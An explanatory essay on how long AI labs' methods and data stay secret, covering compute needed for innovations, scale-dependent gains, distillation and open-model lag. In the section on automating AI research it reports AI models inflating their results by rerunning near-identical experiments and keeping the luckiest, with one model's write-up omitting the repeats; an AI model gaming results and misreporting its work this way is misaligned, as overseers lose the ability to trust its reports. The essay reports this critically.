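Copyright law has so far done more to penalise piracy than to stop training. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, an exception to US copyright, though one warned that such training would often be unlawful in other circumstances. The other held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to withdraw any models. A volunteer group like EleutherAI couldn't pay such a sum, so legal risk may discourage open datasets more than private ones.

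EleutherAI and its partners responded in June 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained with similar compute. So openly licensed text is enough for a respectable model, but performance suffers. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Llama 2 7B scored 45.8 on MMLU, 18 points below the DCLM model.

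### Is private data a more durable secret?

The data that labs now value most was never on the public web. Millidge describes companies paying doctors, people with PhDs and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. The companies also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training and scoring a model. Some are near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon or Airbnb, and they often come with recordings of people completing the tasks.

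This material matters more as labs put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Outsiders can't learn much about how OpenAI did that from public web datasets like FineWeb.

In some ways private data is easier to protect than an architecture. No employee can memorize a million worked answers, so a thief has to move large files, which RAND's monitoring measures are designed to catch. A rival also cannot easily tell from a finished model exactly which examples it was trained on, although distillation partly gets round this.

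The know-how behind the data is much less secure. DCLM's most useful discovery, about which examples a classifier should learn from, is short enough to send in a text message. The outside firms that produce expert data are another weak point. Millidge believes that Surge AI and its competitor Scale AI get most of their revenue from the big labs. People at those firms know a good deal about what their customers are asking for, even if the labs restrict what their own staff can see.

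How long the secret lasts also depends on what makes the data good. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* describes two views. One is that human experts have been critical to recent progress, and a rival would have to hire its own. The other is that environments improved mainly because labs learned what to build, which competitors can learn too, and that AI could then take over much of the work, including thinking up the tasks.

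Synthetic data strengthens the second view. Hugging Face needed only a downloadable Meta model to grade the pages for FineWeb-Edu, much as LAION used CLIP to replace OpenAI's private image collection. Whenever a developer publishes a strong model, it also gives outsiders a better tool for making data. How much a private collection is worth depends a lot on whether synthetic text can keep improving models once developers run short of new web pages, which Patel and Han didn't test.

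A private dataset probably stays secret longer than an architecture does, mostly because it is expensive to recreate. A rival with a billion dollars can commission its own experts and environments, and may need only some months to do it, but a university or a volunteer group can't. The move to private data therefore shuts out the sort of people who built ImageNet and the Pile more effectively than it shuts out a well-funded foreign competitor.

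## How much compute it takes to develop a new method

If developing a method took as much compute as training a leading model, a government that controlled chips would also control the development of new methods. FlashAttention and Mamba suggest that development often takes far less, but two examples aren't enough to establish this. Barnett's 2025 study, the first systematic one on the question, covers 36 innovations.

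### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett chose two models whose developers had described their training in unusual detail, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Both came out in 2024 and were among the best open models at the time. He listed the pre-training methods used in them and their direct predecessors. He selected methods because the developers had used them, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

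For each method, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper. The total for the transformer paper is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about twelve times what the basic version alone took, because it includes a larger model and many test variants. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The eight chips Google used for the transformer were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

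Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations. Most of these needed only a short test because they don't change the mathematics, but a short test can still require many chips. Testing one 2021 method for dividing a model among chips took hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of these methods researchers could have developed under a compute cap. A limit at GPT-2's training compute, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half. The figures in his appendix allow a more detailed count:

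| Cap on total operations (FLOP) | Innovations from 2014–2023 that fit (of 28) | Innovations from 2024 that fit (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 | 0 |
| 10^21 | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 23 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 26 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 28 | 8 |

Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A cap at that level would have allowed 21 of the 36 methods to be developed, but none of the eight from 2024. The finding that about half could be developed under a cap therefore reflects a decade of mostly small experiments, and it may be a poor guide to the effect of a cap introduced today. MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would have allowed all 36, though some might have needed approval.

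The result for hardware is less certain, because only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure. Thirteen of those fit within eight H100s, and another is right at the limit. But ten of the twelve innovations that took more than 10^22 FLOP have no hardware figure, and most of them probably needed more than eight H100s. A cap of eight H100s would therefore probably have blocked a larger share of all 36 innovations than of the 23 with figures.

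Experiments are also getting bigger. Leaving out the nine negligible cases, the number of operations per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). A dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing speed as the year before, so researchers were also spending more.

If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP (again excluding the negligible cases) and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for the leading models of 2025. But the trend measures how much compute researchers used, which may be well above what they needed, since people with plenty of chips have little reason to design experiments that use less compute.

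### What the catalogue leaves out

The totals leave out failed experiments, and nobody knows how much compute those took. If every project used ten times the compute it reported, 15 innovations would have fit under a cap at GPT-2's level, instead of 21. That is a noticeable drop, but Barnett's conclusion still holds for the methods that needed less compute, because the amounts range over more than five orders of magnitude.

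He also counts only the compute used in the paper that introduced each method. That leaves out earlier work the inventors relied on and later tests at full scale, which can use much more compute, as Nvidia's comparison of Mamba and the transformer did. The catalogue covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning.

Leaving out closed labs may matter most. OpenAI recently published figures on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed set of data from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. More compute, better data and better methods could each have contributed, but a catalogue of methods in open models would miss any methods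 that OpenAI kept secret.

Barnett concludes that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware to develop methods like these. This follows for most of the older innovations, but it is harder to defend for the kind of experiment DeepSeek and Meta were running by 2024. The conclusion also doesn't cover how much a rival could gain from the methods it developed.

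### Where the innovations came from

Barnett gives each of the 36 entries a single label, academic for 7 and industry for 29. The count gives every entry equal weight, so a small change to the transformer counts as much as the transformer itself. Two ideas also appear twice, because DeepSeek tested or adapted them after other companies introduced them.

These labels don't allow separate totals for small companies, volunteer groups or mixed teams. DataComp-LM, the dataset project described earlier, counts as academic even though people from Apple took part. The 2021 method for dividing models among chips counts as industry, although researchers from Stanford worked on it with Nvidia and Microsoft. Rotary position embedding, a way of telling a model the order of its tokens, came from Zhuiyi, a small Chinese company, and has the same label as work from Google.

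Developers also tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, which inflates both the industry total and the Chinese one. Excluding those five raises the universities' share only slightly, from 19% to 23% (7 of 31).

Six of the seven university innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP to develop, compared with 12 of the 29 from industry. Companies also produced eight of the nine methods for spreading training over many chips, which few universities could have tested. A strict cap on compute would therefore have restricted company research more than university research, at least in this sample.

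### Why a gain can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much compute an innovation saves, which can't be inferred from how much it took to develop. In a study first published in 2025 and since revised, they changed one part of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two, including the choice of optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. When they undid four of the improvements made since 2017, the older version needed more compute by roughly the same factor at every size they tested.

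Compared with older networks, however, transformers saved more compute when the models had to predict text more accurately. Before the transformer, many language models used long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. From each model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, they subtracted 1.9, the part they estimated no model can remove. To bring the rest down to 3.4, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and to bring it down to 2.5, it needed 29 times as much.

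As a simplified example, suppose an old and a new design perform equally well at 10^16 FLOP. Each further step of improvement multiplies the compute needed by ten with the new design and by twenty with the old one.

| Steps of improvement | Compute with new design (FLOP) | Compute with old design (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^16 | 10^16 | 1 |
| 1 | 10^17 | 2 × 10^17 | 2 |
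| 3 | 10^19 | 8 × 10^19 | 8 |
| 6 | 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 64 |

The gain grows from the first row to the last without any further invention. A developer who tested the new design at 10^16 FLOP would have found it useless, even though it gives a 64-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP.

The other change whose value grew with compute was a new rule for choosing a model's size. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found, in work known as Chinchilla, that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the newer one gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from switching to the newer rule is a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 ×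 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. These gains apply only if developers had been following the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

They then estimated total progress between 2012 and 2023 by extending their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The factor of 352 comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers, the 3.7 from the new sizing rule, and the 2.6 from everything else included in the estimate. The reported total, calculated before rounding, is 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, the first two account for 88% of it. At 10^16 FLOP, total progress over the same period might have been only 20-fold.

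### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, so estimating the total gain requires extending a line by roughly five orders of magnitude, and a small error in its slope can change the estimate greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, keeping the result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put the gain above 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, discussing that version, called the extrapolation heroic and wanted someone to repeat the experiment with more compute.

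The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues had only eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, for three days of final experiments, which limited how many settings they could try.

The claim that two changes account for most of the measured gain is more robust than the estimate of the total, because it held for every slope tested. It leaves out improvements in data.

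The measured yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions may therefore come from developers applying an old one at increasing scale. If so, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also stop part of the algorithmic progress.

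### What helps a developer with few chips

Sanderson and colleagues tested the methods as someone with little compute would, on two versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | What it does | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
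| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares keys and values between attention heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A small developer can clearly benefit from published methods. But the gains from the first group shrank as the model grew, so calling them independent of scale is a slight overstatement. The last two methods improved with size but never beat the plain model. Their benefit in much larger models is inferred from other studies, and multi-query attention mainly makes a trained model more efficient to run. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped each run at 50,000 steps, while fully training the full-size version takes about 600,000.

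They conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but can't prevent all of it. Even with a fixed stock of chips, researchers could keep finding improvements like those in the first three rows. The most valuable methods they reviewed, including the transformer and mixture-of-experts, bring larger benefits as compute grows.

### Cheap to invent, most valuable at scale

Barnett thinks compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may slow it substantially. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Barnett counts how many inventions a cap would have prevented, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much developers gained from those inventions.

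The transformer fits both accounts. It took little compute to invent, yet most of its value went to developers who later trained models with hundreds or thousands of times as much compute. Someone limited to small training runs could have read the same paper and gained far less. The largest developers therefore benefit more than they do in the simple model of Pilz and colleagues, where a shared method gives everyone the same gain.

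The sizing rule took much more compute to discover. Barnett puts the Chinchilla work at 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, over 2,600 times the transformer's total. OpenAI's researchers had already got the rule wrong, partly because they relied on models too small to show the right balance. Labs still have this problem. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale" but disappoint at large scale. Researchers may also drop an idea that would have worked at large scale, and this mistake is harder to notice because they never run the larger test.

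Limiting compute would mostly leave people free to have new ideas, but it would make it harder to find out which ones matter and to benefit from them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the history of such algorithms moderate evidence that limiting research without limiting compute would be ineffective. Developers could keep enlarging their training runs and get more out of the methods they already had.

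### Would the ideas have come without cheap compute?

Both studies look at which past advances a compute limit would have blocked, and assume that research would otherwise have followed the same path. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this misses the main effect, because researchers find methods through trial and error and make the process look tidier when they write their papers. In the commenter's view, if chips had stopped improving in 2011, researchers would have tried fewer things, spent more time hand-tuning small improvements, and tested good ideas on such a small scale that nobody noticed them. The commenter adds that deep learning took off only once graduate students could afford suitable graphics cards.

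That is a good reason to doubt that the innovations needing less compute than a cap allows would all have appeared when they did. But it applies to some controls more than others. Another commenter replied that trial and error needs many small runs, and most proposals restrict only large ones. A tax on all AI chips would make small runs more expensive too, but it would burden everyone who uses the chips.

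Barnett expects researchers under a strict cap to adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. They might also turn to methods designed for small models. Such a shift would make up for some of the lost compute, and it would be a particular problem for regulators because the resulting methods would suit the clusters that are hardest to find.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees a related problem with limiting pre-training. Labs would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to look for better ways to train. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, with about the same pre-training loss. A limit that counted only pre-training compute would have missed most of that improvement.

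### Can AI models do the research?

All these estimates assume that people invent the methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarised an Epoch AI test of whether AI models could do this instead. The models had to develop a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. That method was published so recently that the first two models in the test had never seen it.

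OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong starting method and no internet access. If the chips were H100s running at half speed, that is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which exceeds the compute it took to develop 23 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, apparently by adapting known methods. But its version slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

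Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest outcomes, although their working notes show that they recognised the problem. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of handing the work to the models.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, and Fable 5.1 abandoned an attempt to rebuild it. Neither matched the original. This suggests that these models still have difficulty carrying out an idea even when they don't have to come up with it. But the test covers only one method, and the models may be better at other kinds of research. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that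 an automated researcher could improve datasets simply by training models on different versions and comparing the results.

AI already speeds up parts of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

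If AI could do a researcher's whole job, a lab could add researchers by adding chips. Compute would then limit how many ideas a lab has as well as how many it can test, and the labs with the most chips would gain most. Their top researchers already run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Barnett fears that a hidden research model would escape a research ban. Such a model could also undermine compute controls if it were used to look for methods that need few chips.

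Some people expect automated research to set off a rapid feedback loop, with better AI finding better methods that produce better AI. In February 2026, Ho explained that this depends on whether doubling all the research done so far would at least double efficiency. Estimates differ on whether it would. Ho had come to think the loop less likely, because automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't get the gains that come from larger training runs. He still gave a 15% chance that, once AI research was automated, efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year.

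## How long a secret method stays secret

A lab that finds a better method has an advantage over its rivals only until they have it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this may take weeks or years. In the few cases where the dates are known, strong rivals needed only months to close most of the gap. The known cases may be a poor sample, though, and a few months can matter a lot in a close race.

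### How a secret ends

The simplest way for a method to leak is through the people who know it, because they talk and change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, which has far less compute. A new employee also brings knowledge that a stolen file would leave out. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the American bomb project, gives the example of research "taste", a sense of which problems are worth working on, which students learn slowly from experienced researchers. A lab can hire someone who has this taste, though spies would struggle to copy it.

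Outsiders can also infer a method from the product. A model's test scores, answers and response times may all give clues to its architecture. Or a rival may discover the same method independently, as Google's researchers nearly did with FlashAttention. In any of these ways, one rival can learn the method while others still don't know it. Publication reveals it to everyone, and the publisher may be a rival that rediscovered it.

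A product often reveals only that something is possible, but that can be enough to start competitors looking for the method. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many people thought impossible until Roger Bannister ran one in 1954. John Landy beat his time 46 days later. A lab that gives an idea a one-in-ten chance of working might assign two or three people to it. Once a competitor is selling the result, the lab knows that a solution exists and can justify assigning many more.

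### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the training method, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1 along with a paper explaining how to train such a model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gets the same 130-day gap by looking up when a closed model first matched R1's score.

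The core of DeepSeek's method is short. The model writes several answers to a question that has a checkable solution, such as a mathematics problem, and a simple program gives each answer a reward r. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If one answer in a group of four is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the right answer has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. DeepSeek trained a preliminary model this way without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. It had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it already had a suitable algorithm when OpenAI mentioned reinforcement learning.

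The 130 days are only a rough measure of how long the secret lasted. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so if the rumour is true, most of its delay was not due to secrecy. But OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it announced o1. In November 2023, the press reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q*. If that project led to o1, as later reports said, the secret had lasted about 14 months by the time DeepSeek published.

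OpenAI may therefore have gained more time by delaying the product's release than by keeping the method secret afterwards. But a company that delays a product for long gives up revenue.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI explain R1 differently. In a joint advisory of September 2026, they allege that DeepSeek trained it on material extracted from American models. The evidence for this is weak. The advisory lists twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and its V3 model between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them came out after R1, and two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. Later updates to R1 might explain some of the entries. The list includes GPT-4o, which came out before R1, but not the reasoning model o1. GPT-4o's answers could have improved DeepSeek's training data, but GPT-4o wasn't a reasoning model and couldn't have shown DeepSeek how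 to build one.

### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in November 2020 at CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. Outsiders learned that the network used attention to compare a protein with related ones, and that it predicted the structure directly with a module that worked the same way however the protein was rotated. DeepMind hadn't yet published the exact architecture, the training tricks or the loss functions, which define the errors that training tries to reduce.

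Within seven months, a small academic team led from the University of Washington built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates from a chart that RoseTTAFold's average score on the contest's proteins was about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may have used only half as much training compute. Both teams published their papers on 15 July 2021, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the gap without DeepMind's help.

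In both cases the rivals were experts already working on the problem, and the leader had told them roughly where to look. A less skilled team might have taken much longer with the same hints.

### Secrets that leave no trace

There is no well-documented case of an AI method this important staying inside one lab for years. But if a lab had kept one secret that long, outsiders would probably not know about it.

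Cryptography provides a counterexample. In 1974, IBM researchers designing what became the US government's standard cipher knew of a powerful way to break ciphers. The technique, now called differential cryptanalysis, compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of slightly different messages. IBM kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their own discovery of it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his colleagues had already known about it. The method is simple enough to teach in a lecture, but it stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years.

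Few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, whereas tens of thousands now work on AI, so a similar secret would be harder to keep today. But the IBM case resembles that of AI training methods that leave no visible sign in the finished model. Anyone could examine the cipher, but nobody could easily tell which attack its designers had guarded against.

The known cases can be misleading about how long secrets last, even if every date is right. Suppose labs make 20 discoveries at the same time. Rivals find ten of them after four months, and the other ten stay secret for five years. Someone who looks for failed secrets two years later will find ten, each lasting four months, but the average for all 20 is 32 months. o1 and AlphaFold 2 are well known partly because both were spectacular and rivals soon came close to them. They are good evidence that some important secrets fail quickly,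 but we can't infer much from them about how often that happens.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

A rival that learns every method still needs chips to use them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined three ways for a lab with a tenth of the compute to keep up with the leaders. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of their models. To close the gap, any of these has to help the smaller lab much more than the larger one.

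Labs with fewer chips probably don't have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips pushes labs such as DeepSeek to look for savings, and they can take risks that would be very expensive in a larger training run. But most of the compute that AI labs buy goes on experiments, so a richer lab can test more ideas. It can also pay its researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after allowing for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and reasoning models, though it concedes that these inventions may not have needed all that compute. Barnett's figures for the transformer support this second point.

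Copying a method is faster than discovering it, as o1 and AlphaFold 2 suggest, but leading labs can copy too, by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring its staff. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could get everything they wanted by copying.

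Epoch AI finds distillation the most promising of the three. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table shows how some of these models scored on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). R1 uses only part of its network for each token, so the table gives model sizes in active parameters.

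| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost much more on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. It also expects several-fold savings across a broad range of abilities, though it calls the evidence for this "shoddy". One example is Ai2's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

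Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together probably don't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it doesn't rule out that they could. That seems about right for a lab competing for the lead, but a lab that wants a cheap model for one narrow task may need far less than a tenth of the leader's compute.

### What distillation takes

In distillation, a rival copies some of what a model can do but doesn't necessarily learn how its developer trained it. A training method can therefore lose much of its value while it is still secret.

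Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes at least 10 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. If each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, following Nathan Lambert, MiniMax obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

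The three US agencies go further and call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They allege that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports Moonshot's reply that K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture. 佘 also points out that Moonshot improved the model again in October, after American labs had strengthened their defences. But according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the October version builds on K3 and differs mainly in having had more reinforcement learning. It could therefore have inherited whatever K3 learned from Claude. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can design its own architecture and still train the model on someone else's outputs.

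The leaders can respond by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to certain customers. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Distillation is also technically limited, because a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings. The rival therefore still needs reinforcement learning environments and the chips to run them.

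### Why the lag in open models is a poor clock

The lag between closed and open-weight models would be a convenient measure of how long secrets last. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the index that Raschka uses. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

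The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gave the top open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

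The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests.

None of these figures measures how long a method stayed secret. A rival might know every method the leader used and still be a year behind because it lacks chips. Another might be only three months behind without knowing any of them, because it distils the leader's models. A third might catch up using different methods of its own while the leader's remain secret.

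Developers also choose when to release a model and what to leave out. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) but didn't release the weights until 4 November. Raschka puts the model 64 days behind on the later date, so 12 of those days came from Moonshot's schedule. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days only because another 29 days had passed. According to Maier, Moonshot had also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which would make it look further behind on a cybersecurity test. Closed labs have release schedules too, and may reach a score privately long before the public sees it.

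### What a temporary lead is worth

Suppose a lab discovers a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold a year, the method is worth

$$\frac{\log 4}{\log 5} \approx 0.86 \text{ years}$$

of growth, or about ten months. A rival with a tenth of the lab's compute is 40 times behind in effective compute until it learns the method. Afterwards it is ten times behind. At fivefold growth, it would need about 27 months to reach the lab's present position without the method and 17 months with it.

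The secret matters more against an equally matched rival. If the lab stops expanding its compute for six months to work on safety and its rival keeps growing at the same rate, the rival's compute increases 2.2-fold.

| | Rival with a tenth of the compute | Rival with equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, without the method | 40 times behind | 4 times behind |
| At the start, with the method | 10 times behind | Level |
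| After six months, without the method | 18 times behind | 1.8 times behind |
| After six months, with the method | 4.5 times behind | 2.2 times ahead |

Despite the six months, the lab stays ahead of the smaller rival whether or not the method leaks, but it stays ahead of the equal rival only if the method remains secret. So if American labs keep their large advantage in chips over Chinese ones, secrecy protects American labs from each other more than it protects the United States from China. The example assumes that the method helps everyone equally. If its gain grows with scale, the smaller rival will get less than a factor of 4 from learning it.

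Labs make many discoveries, and some can stay secret while others leak. If methods improve by a factor g each year, the leader makes all the discoveries and a rival learns each one L years later, the leader's standing advantage is

$$g^{L}$$

A delay of 130 days, as with R1, amounts to a factor of 1.5 if methods improve threefold a year and 2.3 if they improve tenfold. A delay of two years amounts to a factor of 9 or 100 respectively, roughly the range Aschenbrenner hoped for. Even a factor of 2 could give one lab the better product, so companies have reason to keep secrets that do little for national security.

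### Fission and the atomic bomb

Soon after German chemists published the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to withhold results that might lead to a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, and that spring it published evidence that fission releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. American physicists organised a voluntary system for withholding papers only in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission research had disappeared from Western journals, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and warned Stalin.

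Espionage later supplied much of the detail. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. Two separate sources supplied the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in 1949. The US government also released an official history, the Smyth Report, five days after it bombed Hiroshima, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. The study concludes that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb within a few years even without spies, but that the time they saved may still have mattered strategically.

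The closest parallel with AI is that the leak weakened a control on materials. The Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made the simpler bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The stolen design let the Soviet Union use plutonium, which it could make from poorer ore. A stolen training method could similarly help a lab that export controls have left short of chips.

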